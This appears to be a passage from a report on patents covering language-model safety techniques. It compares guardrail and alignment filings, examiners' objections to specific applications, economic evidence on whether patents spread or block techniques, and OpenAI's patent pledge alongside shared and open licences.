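Research on human feedback made up 39 per cent of the papers. It covers methods such as having people or other models rate a model's answers, and having two models argue so that a human judge can spot errors more easily. None of OpenAI's 49 filings appears to be mainly about such methods. Research on unusual inputs, the subject closest to guardrails, made up only 13 per cent.

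The study counted only research on developing models safely, so it would have left out some work on monitoring models after release. Its figures are also more than two years old. It found no papers on controlling models that might be working against their developer's intentions, but some may well have been published since.

Together, the two studies suggest that patents can fill a gap in the research literature. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies publish little about how they protect systems in use. OpenAI's filings on custom assistants and computer use describe such protections but give no evidence of how well they work.

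### Why the patents and papers cover different work

Nobody can now patent some basic alignment methods because researchers published them too long ago. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model, was described in 2017. OpenAI filed its first patent application five years later, when the basic method had long been prior art. But a company can still patent a new improvement if it files soon enough. The three companies in Delaney and colleagues' study published 31 papers on human feedback in two and a half years. They could have applied for patents on any new techniques before releasing them, so publication alone cannot explain the lack of patents on this newer work.

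Companies may also forgo patents to keep their methods secret. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving quickly, with patents in a supporting role. Secrecy could well be why companies don't patent unpublished training methods, but it doesn't explain why they don't patent methods they have described in papers, because publication ends the secrecy. It better explains why they withhold the data and settings that make a published method work well, as OpenAI did with its users' prompts.

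Companies may also be publishing less than they used to. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. They suggest competition and Google DeepMind's greater involvement in products as possible causes. Delaney and colleagues point out that safety research can also make a model more useful, which gives companies a reason to keep it from competitors. A company may also want to hide its defences from attackers, or may not want to spend time writing a paper.

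PatentVest's simpler rule is that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. PatentVest says every group of patents follows this rule, and Canvas and Sora's editing tools do, since any user can see them. But several other filings cover work that outsiders cannot observe, such as removing personal data from training material, correcting the labels for OpenAI's moderation model and rewriting image captions before training. Another application covers a reasoning model's private reasoning, which the system discards before the user sees the answer.

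A connection to a product explains more of the filings, and it also fits HiddenLayer's patents best. Most of the inventions on PatentVest's list correspond to something OpenAI offers, including those that work out of sight. For example, OpenAI offers moderation as a service for developers, and the policy check is part of its system for building custom assistants. An alignment method is harder to describe as a separate feature because it usually affects the whole model.

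Anthropic's classifiers protect a commercial product, yet it published them in detail and has no known patent on them, so a connection to products does not explain its choices. Reputation may be part of the reason. Delaney and colleagues argue that a good safety record helps companies attract customers and skilled staff. A paper or a public challenge probably does more for a company's reputation than a patent. However, Anthropic could have filed a patent application first and still gained the same publicity.

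The delay before publication could hide a change of strategy at either company. PatentVest's July 2026 list could include most of the applications OpenAI first filed up to about January 2025, but only a few later ones that became public early. The delay therefore cannot explain why two and a half years of earlier filings contain so little on alignment, though OpenAI may have started to patent alignment methods since then. Nearly all the applications it first filed in 2025 should be public by mid-2027, unless it asked the patent office to keep them secret.

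## What examiners' files show about novelty

A company describes its own invention in the specification. The examiner's file adds an outsider's view, because the examiner must search for earlier work and explain each rejection in a written decision, called an office action. The applicant then replies, often by narrowing the claims. Once the USPTO publishes an application, anyone can read this correspondence to see what the office thinks was already known and how much the applicant gave up.

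### The four tests

A claim has to pass four tests, usually known by their section numbers in the US patent statute:

- **Eligibility (section 101).** The law excludes abstract ideas, including mathematics and steps that a person could carry out mentally. A claim that involves such an idea can still pass if it puts the idea to practical use, for instance by improving how a computer works.
- **Novelty (section 102).** A claim fails if a single earlier document describes every feature of it.
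- **Obviousness (section 103).** A claim also fails if a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found the differences from earlier work obvious. Examiners often combine two or three documents and give a reason why someone would have put them together.
- **Clarity and support (section 112).** The claims must be clear, and the specification must describe what they cover and explain how to make and use it.

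An examiner can cite another inventor's US application with an earlier filing date, even if the patent office published it only after the applicant filed. Such a rejection shows that somebody else filed first, but not that the idea was common knowledge.

Prosecution Insights reproduces office actions from six files on language model safety. All six applications were still pending in April or May 2026.

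| Applicant and number | What it claims | Grounds in the latest action | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 18/806,572 | Rewriting a model's answers | All four tests, and double patenting | Reply, March 2026 |
| Cisco, 18/931,535 | Controlling responses by type of task | Obviousness | Interview request, March 2026 |
| Cisco, 18/394,016 | Detecting attacks from changes of topic | Obviousness, clarity and support | Third rejection, March 2026 |
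| Micro Focus, 18/769,346 | Monitoring prompts and outputs | Obviousness, clarity | Reply to second rejection, March 2026 |
| Microsoft, 18/516,862 | Separating outside data from instructions | Eligibility, clarity | Second rejection, March 2026 |
| Nvidia, 17/846,866 | Training a model not to produce restricted text | Eligibility, obviousness, clarity | Fifth rejection, April 2026 |

### HiddenLayer's attempt to widen a patent

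HiddenLayer already owns a patent on rewriting a model's answers, US 12,111,926, which Trea dates to October 2024. Its claims require the system to respond to some malicious prompts by having a second model rewrite the first model's answer, and to others by blocking the sender's network or device address. The second model follows "obfuscation instructions", such as an instruction to delete part of the text. A rival system that rewrote answers but never blocked an address would fall outside the claims' wording.

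The newer application, filed in August 2024, leaves out the blocking. Prosecution Insights' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Output Obfuscation* (2026) shows that the examiner rejected all 22 claims. One ground was double patenting, a rule against using a second patent to extend an owner's rights over essentially the same invention. HiddenLayer can overcome that objection with a terminal disclaimer, giving up any extra years of protection, so the objection is little evidence of what other companies had done.

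In the novelty rejection, the examiner found that a patent by Jain already described six of HiddenLayer's claims. In Jain's system, a model writes a code sample, the system tests it, and a language model uses the sample and any error to produce a new version. HiddenLayer's claim 11 covers checking a model's output for "malicious or undesired content" and having a model revise it. The examiner treated a failed test as undesired content. This suggests that HiddenLayer's claim was broad enough to cover correcting faulty code, not that Jain had built the same defence.

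For the claims that cover checking the prompt first, the examiner combined Jain with an application by Ohayon, which is much closer to HiddenLayer's idea. Ohayon's "protection unit" classifies inputs as legitimate or malicious and can send an attacker false or random results. So HiddenLayer does not seem to have been alone in thinking of misleading an attacker instead of refusing to answer.

The examiner also objected to "requires modification" as unclear, asking whether it covered a spelling mistake, sensitive data or a breach of policy. But the examiner did not object to "malicious" or "undesired" as unclear, although the specification defines them loosely.

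### What applicants give up

Micro Focus's file shows that it narrowed its claims. Its first claim originally covered monitoring a model's prompts and outputs, identifying anything anomalous and taking some action. The examiner rejected this as not new, apparently based on the Jones application, whose "generative AI security engine" checks both prompts and answers. The engine can also keep sensitive material out of training data.

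Micro Focus responded by limiting the action to four specific responses, such as quarantining an application or killing a thread (stopping one strand of a running program). The examiner accepted that Jones did not describe these, but still rejected the claim as obvious by combining Jones with a patent application by Mantin, in which the system can block a user's session. According to Prosecution Insights, the examiner was "interpreting blocking a session as killing a thread". Micro Focus could contest this broad reading, since a program can block a session without stopping a thread. Still, the company has stopped trying to claim the general idea of monitoring prompts and acting on what it finds. The examiner also indicated that one narrower claim would be allowable if Micro Focus rewrote it to stand alone and fixed the remaining clarity problem.

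It is unclear who owns the Jones application. One passage contains the phrase "item listing system", which also appears in the title of an eBay application, Prosecution Insights' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Presentation Engine in an Item Listing System* (2026). If eBay also owns the Jones application, the closest earlier work in Micro Focus's file came from an online marketplace, not a security company.

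Cisco tried to narrow its application on changes of topic by specifying how the system measures variation within a single prompt, which is to compare the prompt's word vectors with one another. The examiner replied that the specification did not contain this, and applicants may not add to a specification. This part of the rejection therefore concerns Cisco's drafting and is not evidence that anyone else had thought of the method.

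### A rejection built from two documents

Cisco's other application, on task control, covers a device that identifies the type of task in a prompt and its context, authorises the prompt, and then decides whether the model's response may go back to the user. An employer might use such a system to let staff summarise contracts but not look up salaries. A similar application, Trea's *Data Controls Using Prompt Processing Units*, describes blocking a prompt that would make the model access off-limits data.

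The examiner rejected all 20 of Cisco's task control claims as obvious from two earlier applications. Fan's application describes an assistant that can book a flight or lock a front door, sometimes after the user authorises the action. Channapattan's includes a filter for malicious language in users' questions.

The rejection is only weak evidence that Cisco's design was already familiar. Neither passage closely matches Cisco's claim. In Fan's example the user gives permission, whereas in Cisco's claim the device does. Channapattan's passage is about screening users' questions, while the disputed part of Cisco's claim is about screening responses. The examiner also wrote that it would have been obvious to modify "Thomas", a name that does not appear among the cited works, perhaps because the text came from another office action. Prosecution Insights shows that Cisco asked to discuss the rejection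 with the examiner.

### When a defence counts as an abstract idea

The examiner of HiddenLayer's patent application reasoned that a person could read a prompt and decide whether it was malicious. The examiner compared having a second model edit the answer to a person striking out social security numbers as a supervisor instructed. In the examiner's view, using a language model instead of a person did not make the idea eligible for a patent.

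Microsoft received a similar objection, even though its examiner no longer objected on the basis of earlier work. After Microsoft amended its claims, the examiner withdrew the obviousness rejection and wrote that all 20 would be allowable if the company resolved the eligibility and clarity problems, according to Prosecution Insights. The claims involve separating outside data from instructions and transforming that data, for example by encoding it or inserting a special character throughout. This closely resembles Spotlighting, which Microsoft already uses. An application can therefore fail even when the technique is in use and the examiner considers it new.

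Nvidia's application is the only one of the six that covers an alignment method. Prosecution Insights' *Neural Network-Based Language Restriction* (2026) describes claims that cover prompting a language model to produce restricted text, adding that text to the training data as negative examples, and adjusting the model's parameters to make such text less likely. Nvidia filed in June 2022, so at least one large company was trying to patent an alignment method before ChatGPT came out.

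The examiner called this a mental process, writing that "A human can update a weigh value with no need for a machine". That may be true of one number, but a large language model can have billions. The examiner's stronger objection is that Nvidia's claims do not specify how training changes the parameters, so they cover almost any way of getting the desired result.

The obviousness rejection starts from an application by Werner on finding and redacting confidential terms in workplace messages. Nvidia argues that Werner does not train a model on text the same model generated. The examiner's own summary seems to support Nvidia, because Werner's training material includes emails and non-disclosure agreements, and the aim is to recognise confidential terms. The examiner relies on an application by Shih for part of what Werner lacks. In Shih, a trained model's output goes back into its training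 data.

The rules on eligibility are also changing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says patent office guidance from 2019 and 2024 focuses on concrete technological improvements. Its *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI Assisted Inventions* lists two important decisions from 2025. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, an appeals court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for eligibility. In *Desjardins*, a patent office panel set aside an eligibility rejection of a method for training a model on new tasks without losing what it had already learned. *Desjardins* could help Nvidia if the company can show that its claims improve the model itself.

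These files are only a weak test of whether US law favours guardrails over alignment methods. Examiners objected that Nvidia's application, the only one on alignment, was abstract, and they raised the same objection to two of the five applications on guardrails. The difference is in the expected direction, but one alignment filing cannot establish a pattern.

### How alike the designs are

In most of the guardrail designs in these files, software between the user and the model checks what passes through and can block or change it. HiddenLayer calls this software a proxy, Ohayon a protection unit and Jones a security engine. Alfardan, whose application the examiner cited against Micro Focus, calls it an "LLM firewall".

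The examiners relied on eight earlier applications in the Micro Focus file and the two Cisco files. The patent office published at least seven of them after Micro Focus or Cisco had filed, so the companies could not simply have copied the layout from each other's applications. Several groups of inventors probably arrived at similar designs independently, or adapted the same familiar tools, such as network firewalls and email filters.

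Their methods of detecting an attack differ more. Cisco looks for changes of topic. Maddux's application, which examiners mention in both the Cisco and Micro Focus files, uses a neural network to examine how strongly a prompt relates to a set of rules added to it. Micro Focus's examiner also listed an application by Cefalu whose main idea, incompatible tokens, is also in Preamble's patent.

Examiners' citations probably make the designs look more alike than they are, because examiners look for matches and can combine several documents to cover a claim's features. Still, a company is unlikely to get a new patent on the basic layout alone. A claim on a particular way of detecting or responding to attacks is more likely to be granted, but competitors can avoid it more easily.

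### What a rejection or a grant means

US examiners reject most applications at least once. The six examiners in these files had together granted 1,887 of the 2,281 applications they had resolved, or 83 per cent, according to figures from Prosecution Insights. Those applications covered many subjects, so the figure does not predict what will happen to these six applications. An applicant can pay to continue even after a "final" rejection, as Cisco has done once and Nvidia twice.

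Some of the examiners' reasoning is also thin. One of Cisco's narrower claims covers detecting a malicious prompt without a machine learning model. The examiner rejected it by citing "paragraph 79" without saying which of two documents it came from.

Examiners can miss earlier work too. In the latest rejections, apart from Microsoft's, they relied on 15 earlier works, all of them patents or patent applications. Yet much work on language model safety first appears in research papers or open-source programs. OpenAI's researchers, for example, described their moderation classifier in a paper in August 2022, before HiddenLayer, Cisco or Micro Focus filed these applications. The paper might not have been grounds for rejecting any of their claims, but it is an obvious place to look for earlier work on classifying harmful prompts.

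Earlier work sometimes turns up only after a patent is granted. Unified Patents reports finding prior art against US patent 11,257,272, on generating artificial images, which the owner had already asserted against seven companies. Unified Patents helps companies challenge patents, so it is not a neutral source.

A grant means only that the examiner found no sufficient legal reason to refuse the claims. A company could patent a filter that misses most attacks, as long as the claims passed the four tests.

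## What studies of other fields show about patents and the spread of techniques

A company that patents a guardrail has to publish how it works, but can then stop others from using it. Economists disagree about which of these effects matters more for the spread of new techniques. The best evidence comes from fields such as drugs, electronics and genetics. None of the studies discussed here covered safety techniques for language models, so their results apply to guardrails only by analogy.

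### Why patents might help or hinder

According to the disclosure argument, patents spread knowledge because inventors who might have kept a technique secret publish it instead. Others can learn from it, avoid repeating the work and find out whom to ask for a licence. A patent also makes licensing safer for the owner, who can describe the technique to a possible customer without losing control of it. If this argument is right, inventors should build more on earlier work when patents come out sooner or become easier to read.

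The blocking argument is that patents slow progress because anyone who wants to build on an invention must first reach a deal with its owner. The cost rises when a product uses many inventions and each owner wants a fee. If this argument is right, follow-on work should increase when a court cancels a patent.

Both predictions can be correct. A cancelled patent stays public, so cancellation removes the exclusive right but not the information.

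In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) use a simple model to show why theory alone cannot settle the question. Suppose a company has invented a filter, and either of two start-ups could build an improved version for $6 million. The improvement would be worth either $10 million or $8 million to the start-up that patented it. The start-ups know which value is correct, but the filter's inventor does not.

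Without a patent on the original filter, both start-ups are free to build, but each worries that the other will win the race. In the model, at least one of them builds the improvement 96 per cent of the time if it is worth $10 million, and 75 per cent of the time if it is worth $8 million. With a patent, the owner licenses only one start-up, so there is no race, and makes a single offer. The start-up would accept a fee of $2 million in either case, but would pay $4 million only if the improvement were worth $10 million. The outcome depends on how likely the higher value is:

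| Chance that the improvement is worth $10 million | Fee the owner asks | Chance that someone builds it, with a patent | Chance without a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2 million | 100% | 83% |
| 60% | $4 million | 60% | 88% |

The patent helps at 40 per cent because it spares the start-ups a wasteful race, but it does harm at 60 per cent because the owner risks asking for a high fee and sometimes gets no deal.

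### When a court cancels a patent

Simply comparing cancelled patents with surviving ones would be misleading, because the owner of a promising technology may spend more on defending it in court, and other inventors may be keen to build on it whatever the court decides. Galasso and Schankerman avoided this problem by using the fact that the US appeals court for patent cases assigns three judges to each case at random. Some judges are much more likely than others to invalidate a patent. One voted to do so in 24 per cent of cases and another in 76 per cent.

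One study examined 1,357 court decisions from 1983 to 2008 and counted how often other owners' patents cited each disputed patent in the five years after the ruling. Applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has cancelled them.

Cancelling a patent increased citations to it by about 50 per cent on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that new inventors had entered the field. Publicity from the court case would probably have increased citations sooner.

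The effect varied greatly by field. Galasso and Schankerman estimate increases of 178 per cent in computers and communications, 203 per cent in electronics, and 320 per cent in medical instruments and biotechnology. They found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. Blocking was concentrated in fields where products combine many inventions and patents have many different owners. They calculated the estimate for each field from those two features. When they analysed computer patents separately, the estimated effect was larger but much less precise, and for electronics alone it was not significant.

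The effect also depended on the size of the patent owner and of the firms citing the patent. When the court cancelled a patent whose owner had received more than 102 patents in the previous five years, citations from small firms rose by about 520 per cent. No other combination of sizes showed a significant effect. A small firm has few patents of its own to offer in exchange, so it may find it harder to reach a deal with the owner.

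Patents that reach the appeals court are unusually valuable, and even most of these showed no clear effect. Some of the new citations may come from inventors who switched from a rival technology to the newly free one, though Galasso and Schankerman estimate that this explains only about a fifth of the increase. For medical instruments, they got similar results when they counted requests for regulatory approval instead of citations. But their method cannot show what would happen without any patents, because the inventors in these cases expected patents when they did their work.

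Studies of human genes give a less consistent picture. Galasso and Schankerman cite two earlier studies of biomedical research in which intellectual property rights reduced follow-on work by roughly 20 to 40 per cent. But Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found no important effect on average. They traced later scientific research and commercial investment for gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. Genes that companies went on to patent had looked more valuable beforehand, so a simple comparison would have attributed to patents some research that would have happened anyway. They used two methods to deal with this problem.

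This finding may conflict with the court study less than it seems to, because Sampat and Williams's average includes many patents that nobody would litigate, while the court study covers only patents valuable enough to justify an appeal.

### When patents become easier to read

Before November 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted them. A new law then introduced the 18-month rule and its opt-out for US-only filings. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate opposing the idea, arguing that it would harm inventors.

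*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) tests the law's effects by comparing 316,563 US patents with European filings on the same inventions, which had always been published after 18 months. The final version (2023) estimates that the law made US patents public about a year and a half sooner.

After the law moved publication closer to the filing date, US patents received 14.7 per cent more citations over ten years relative to their European counterparts. They also collected their first few citations 25 to 29 per cent faster. Part of that increase in speed is automatic, because the researchers counted from the filing date and patents were now published sooner after it. The most similar patents became slightly less alike, which suggests less duplicated work.

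Hegde and colleagues found no sign of the harm the laureates feared. Research spending rose about 4 per cent more at firms whose patent publications the law had brought forward by an extra 16 months. The law made little difference to citations for inventions filed under an international treaty, which were already in a single searchable collection. Earlier publication seems to help mainly when the information is otherwise hard to find.

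A study of patent libraries also supports the disclosure argument. Before the internet, few places outside Washington held complete patent documents, but from 1975 to 1997 the patent office expanded its network of libraries to every state. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared areas around the new patent libraries with areas around similar libraries that held other government documents. After a patent library opened, patenting within 15 miles rose by 8 to 20 per cent, depending on the comparison group. Most of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere, so inventors had probably learned from the documents. The effect was strongest in chemistry.

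Surveys show more directly whether people read patents, though they rely on what respondents remember. Ouellette surveyed nanotechnology researchers for *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012). According to a summary on IPWatchdog (2013), 64 per cent of the 211 respondents had read patents. Ouellette concludes from the survey and some case studies that patents contain useful technical information, but that disclosure could be better. One proposal is to make patent owners answer good-faith questions from skilled researchers trying to reproduce an invention.

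Chien is more critical in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, arguing that the average patent is full of legalese and vague language and teaches poorly. Furman and colleagues also describe legal scholars' concern that inventors avoid reading patents because doing so could expose them to a claim of wilful infringement.

### Why the results differ

The studies examined different changes. Some looked at court decisions that removed the right to exclude competitors, though the information in the patents stayed public. Others looked at libraries and earlier publication, which made patent information easier to get without affecting the exclusive right. So it can be true both that patent libraries encourage invention and that some patents block it.

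The field also matters. The table compares the court study's estimates with Harhoff's survey of inventors, which Furman and colleagues cite. The two sources classify technologies somewhat differently, so the rows match only roughly.

| Field | Change in citations after a court cancels a patent | Average time inventors say they save by reading patents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | No significant effect | 25 hours |
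| Mechanical engineering | No significant effect | 5 hours |
| Instruments | +320% (medical instruments and biotechnology) | 5 hours |
| Electrical engineering | +203% (electronics) | 3 hours |
| Computers and communications | +178% | Not listed separately |

Readers seem to learn the most from patents in chemistry, which is also where patents block other inventors the least. A chemical patent can show the exact molecule, so readers know both what the inventor made and what the patent covers. In electronics, a product may combine hundreds of inventions, and the wording of a claim is often open to dispute. Patents in such fields can therefore be less useful to read and harder to negotiate over.

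### Knowing about a technique and using it

A technique can become widely known without being widely used, for instance if its owner refuses to license it. It can also spread as a product that customers run without knowing how it works. For example, a bank that buys a guardrail may learn almost nothing about the classifier inside it.

The antibiotic Zithromax shows that knowledge from a patent can reach another company within months, even when a product based on it takes about a decade to reach patients in the United States. Furman and colleagues describe how the drug company Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds without much success and was close to giving up in 1980. Its chemists then came across a patent from the Yugoslavian firm Pliva on a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version six months after Pliva's patent came out. It later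 reached a licensing agreement with Pliva, and US regulators approved the drug in 1991.

Most of the evidence above concerns knowledge and new inventions. A citation shows that a later patent is related to an earlier one, but a company that installs a patented filter without inventing anything produces no citation. Even the court study, which comes closest to measuring the effect of needing permission, mainly counted new patents. It can show that a patent discouraged improvements, but not how many businesses went without the original technique.

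Licensing is a better sign of use, although a company may license a technique and never deploy it. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, by Hegde and Luo, examined biomedical licensing deals before and after the 18-month rule. The rule reduced licensing delays by about 10 months on average. Publication can therefore speed up use by helping buyers find inventions, at least in an industry where licensing is common.

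Adoption matters most for safety, because a filter protects people only where somebody runs it. A patent could lead to several better filters and still delay the adoption of the patented one.

### What might carry over to guardrails

Guardrails are software, so the results for computers and electronics are the most relevant. They suggest a greater risk of blocking and a smaller benefit from disclosure than in chemistry. HiddenLayer's patents fit the result on disclosure in one respect. They describe a general design in detail, but two of the three discussed earlier give no error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the design is worth copying.

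Guardrail patents may also have the scattered ownership that Galasso and Schankerman associate with blocking. A product that classifies prompts, reads a model's activations and checks the structure of its answers could overlap with patents or applications from several companies. But many of the claims are narrow, including the broadest one in HiddenLayer's first patent, and patents that are easy to avoid do little to block other companies.

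The size of the owner could matter more than the number of guardrail patents it holds. With 39 granted patents, HiddenLayer would count as a medium-sized owner in the court study, which found no significant blocking by such firms. Google, Microsoft and IBM are large owners. If the pattern holds for guardrails, their patents are more likely to block a start-up than HiddenLayer's are.

Safety techniques also become outdated quickly, which makes disclosure less valuable. Even after the 18-month rule took effect, the average US patent was first cited more than two years after filing. Attackers can find new methods in far less time, and Anthropic has already published an improved version of the classifiers it announced in February 2025. A patent's right to exclude can last longer than its information stays useful. HiddenLayer's first patent, for example, could remain in force until 2044. Its broadest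 claim does not depend on any particular attack, so it could still restrict other companies after today's jailbreaks have stopped working.

Anthropic published research on its classifiers, and OpenAI on its moderation method, before anyone could have learned about them from a patent. In such cases, a patent probably adds little new knowledge, much like the treaty filings that people could already find easily.

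Patents could be more informative about defences that companies would otherwise keep secret. Hegde and colleagues found that publishing patent applications earlier had larger effects in fields where more applicants opted out of early publication. They treat a high opt-out rate as a sign that secrecy is valuable in a field. A guardrail patent may likewise reveal a design that no paper describes, though probably not the most useful details.

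Patent disclosure therefore probably does little to spread well-published safety techniques, and somewhat more to spread knowledge of deployed guardrails. The risk that a patent will block others from using a technique looks greatest where a large company holds a broad patent that a small one cannot easily avoid. How often patents block use depends on whether owners enforce them, license them on easy terms or promise not to assert them.

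## Pledges, open licences and lawsuits in AI

OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively, several other companies have agreed to share some of theirs, and some guardrail models come with a free patent licence. Model developers faced several patent suits in 2026, but none of those reported appears to concern a guardrail or an alignment method.

### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that any patents it obtained would be "shared with the world", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Content Generating AI* (2024). The company's current promise is narrower. It dates from 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024), and OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) repeats it under a date of 4 February 2025. OpenAI pledges to "only use our patents defensively", so long as the other party does not:

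- threaten or assert a claim against OpenAI
- start a proceeding against it
- help someone else do either
- "engage in activities that harm us or our users"

OpenAI does not define "defensively", which usually means countersuing someone who sued first. It also does not limit the first three conditions to patents, so a newspaper that started a copyright proceeding against OpenAI could lose the pledge's protection. The fourth condition does not require any legal action.

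The lawyers Borella and Rich criticise that condition in MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024). They argue that "harm" could include competing with OpenAI, criticising it fairly, or selling a model that hallucinates to customers who also use OpenAI's products. Patent suits are expensive, so companies generally bring them only when an infringer damages their finances or reputation. The exception therefore covers most of the cases in which OpenAI would want to sue. For example, a start-up whose personal data filter took customers from OpenAI would be a likely target for a suit, but the pledge might not protect it.

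Borella and Rich also point out that a statement on a website is not a contract. OpenAI can change or withdraw it, and a company that bought the patents would probably not have to honour it. They conclude that someone OpenAI sued could not use the pledge as a defence. Schultz and Urban (2012), in *Protecting Open Innovation*, are less definite about pledges in general. A defendant might rely on an implied licence, or on estoppel, a rule that can stop an owner from going back on a promise that someone has reasonably relied on. But a start-up that had never heard of the pledge when it built its filter could hardly claim to have relied on it.

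Courts have rarely had to decide what patent pledges mean. In 2020 the drug company Moderna promised not to enforce its covid-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic lasted. It narrowed the promise in March 2022 and later sued Pfizer and BioNTech. The UK High Court allowed Moderna to claim for sales after the change. Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI’s patent pledge*, call the ruling the first judicial analysis of how to interpret and enforce a patent pledge. They assess OpenAI's pledge in light of the ruling and find that its broad conditions and lack of explicit time limits make it hard for others to rely on.

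OpenAI's pledge can be explained more favourably as a way to deter lawsuits. Schultz and Urban describe how companies in industries such as semiconductors build up patents so that any competitor who sues can expect a countersuit. Because suing would be expensive for both sides, they often license each other's patents instead. A company that wants to deter lawsuits this way has to keep the right to countersue, so OpenAI's first three conditions are fairly ordinary, though broader than they need to be.

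Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI might be preparing for suits from competitors and from patent-assertion entities, firms that make money by enforcing patents. Holding patents does not deter those firms, because they sell no products that OpenAI could countersue over. Deterrence also does not explain the harm condition, since a competitor that never sues does not need deterring. OpenAI may have had scammers or hackers in mind, but the condition's wording is not limited to them.

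Even a watertight promise would free few safety techniques, because only about four of OpenAI's own inventions include a substantial guardrail.

### Agreements that bind the owner

Schultz and Urban proposed a stronger alternative, the Defensive Patent License. A company that joins offers every other member a free licence to its patents, on four conditions:

- Members may not start patent suits against one another, although they may countersue.
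- Each member must include all its current and future patents.
- Anyone who buys a member's patents takes on the same obligations.
- A member can leave with six months' notice. The licences it has already granted remain in force, but other members may cancel the ones they gave it.

The second condition addresses a common complaint about pledges, that companies may leave out their valuable patents. IBM, for instance, drew this suspicion when it promised not to assert certain listed patents against open-source software. The third and fourth conditions protect members if an owner sells its patents or changes its mind.

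Members can still sue outsiders or charge them fees, which gives outsiders a reason to join. A start-up with two patents would gain a lot from joining a network that included Microsoft. Microsoft would have to open its entire portfolio in return, so it has much less reason to join. The licence cannot stop an outside patent-assertion entity from suing members, but it does prevent such a firm from using patents bought from one member against the others.

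AI companies have since set up a narrower scheme. In April 2026 Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), with eBay and TD Bank Group as board observers, according to the foundation's press release (2026). ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first ever patent licensing group* also lists Block and Figma as members. These nine companies, which do not include OpenAI or Google, match the number of participants given in CMS's *Patent licensing for AI foundation models*.

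Participants in SAIL get a worldwide, royalty-free licence to one another's patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. Linda Biel, of the firm that manages SAIL, told MLex that the aim is to direct investment into innovation and "not to legal friction".

SAIL may not help much with guardrails. Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation* explains that the scheme deliberately excludes patents on applications and hardware. A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests would probably count as foundation model technology, but a separate filter that a bank puts in front of a rented model looks more like an application. If SAIL classifies them this way, its members have shared the kind of safety technique that companies seem to patent least, and the kind they patent more is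 excluded. That exclusion would matter because the patents of large owners like Microsoft and IBM seem most likely to block start-ups.

Marks & Clerk put the members' combined portfolios at more than 20,000 patents, and ip fray puts them at more than 33,000. These are patents that the companies own or have filed, so the totals are a poor guide to how many the licence covers.

### What an open release permits

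OpenAI has made a firmer commitment on one safety tool, a set of models called gpt-oss-safeguard. The models show their reasoning and classify content according to a written policy that the developer supplies, so a business can change what counts as harmful without retraining them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI based the models on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy them.

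Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes to software gives its users a free patent licence. The licence covers the patent claims that a contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or combined with the software it was added to. Any company, including a competitor of OpenAI, can therefore run gpt-oss-safeguard without worrying about OpenAI patents that the model itself would infringe. A company loses this patent licence if it sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent. Schultz and Urban call such terms patent "peace" provisions and wrote in 2012 that no court had yet tested one.

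The Apache licence covers the released model but not every use of the same idea. It would not give a start-up permission to train its own filter with a method OpenAI had patented, or a bank permission to add a feature covered by a different OpenAI patent, such as a check on an agent's clicks.

An open licence also gives no rights to other people's patents. A bank might use gpt-oss-safeguard as one of several remote classifiers, each detecting a different type of attack, and vary its response accordingly. That could infringe HiddenLayer's first patent, even if OpenAI's licence permits it. Microsoft faces a similar problem with an open-source chip, the Adams Bridge Accelerator. Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*, reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is suing Microsoft for patent infringement over the chip, which Microsoft uses in its data centres.

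Licence terms vary between guardrail models. IBM's Granite Guardian also uses Apache 2.0. Meta releases Llama Guard under its own licence, which requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission. Under that licence, a user who sues over the model loses all rights to it, even if the suit concerns copyright rather than patents. Other AI projects use the MIT licence, which does not mention patents, so their users would have to argue that patent permission was implied.

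The table compares OpenAI's pledge, the Apache licence on gpt-oss-safeguard and the Defensive Patent License in five invented cases. The last column assumes that OpenAI and the user had both joined the Defensive Patent License, which OpenAI has not done.

| Would the user have protection from OpenAI's patents? | OpenAI's pledge | Apache 2.0 | Defensive Patent License |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank runs gpt-oss-safeguard unchanged | Probably | Yes | Yes |
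| A start-up builds a competing filter using a method OpenAI has patented | Doubtful, since competition may count as harm | No | Yes |
| A newspaper runs gpt-oss-safeguard and sues OpenAI over copyright | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company runs gpt-oss-safeguard and starts a suit claiming that the model infringes its patent | No | No | Not once OpenAI cancels the licence |
| OpenAI sells its patents, and the buyer sues a bank for running gpt-oss-safeguard | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |

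### Free use and safety conditions

A patent owner could also use a licence to demand safer behaviour. *A viral license for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly proposes letting developers use licensed code and models only if they commit to practices that ensure safety. The proposal borrows from free software licences, which can require anyone who builds on a program to share the result on the same terms.

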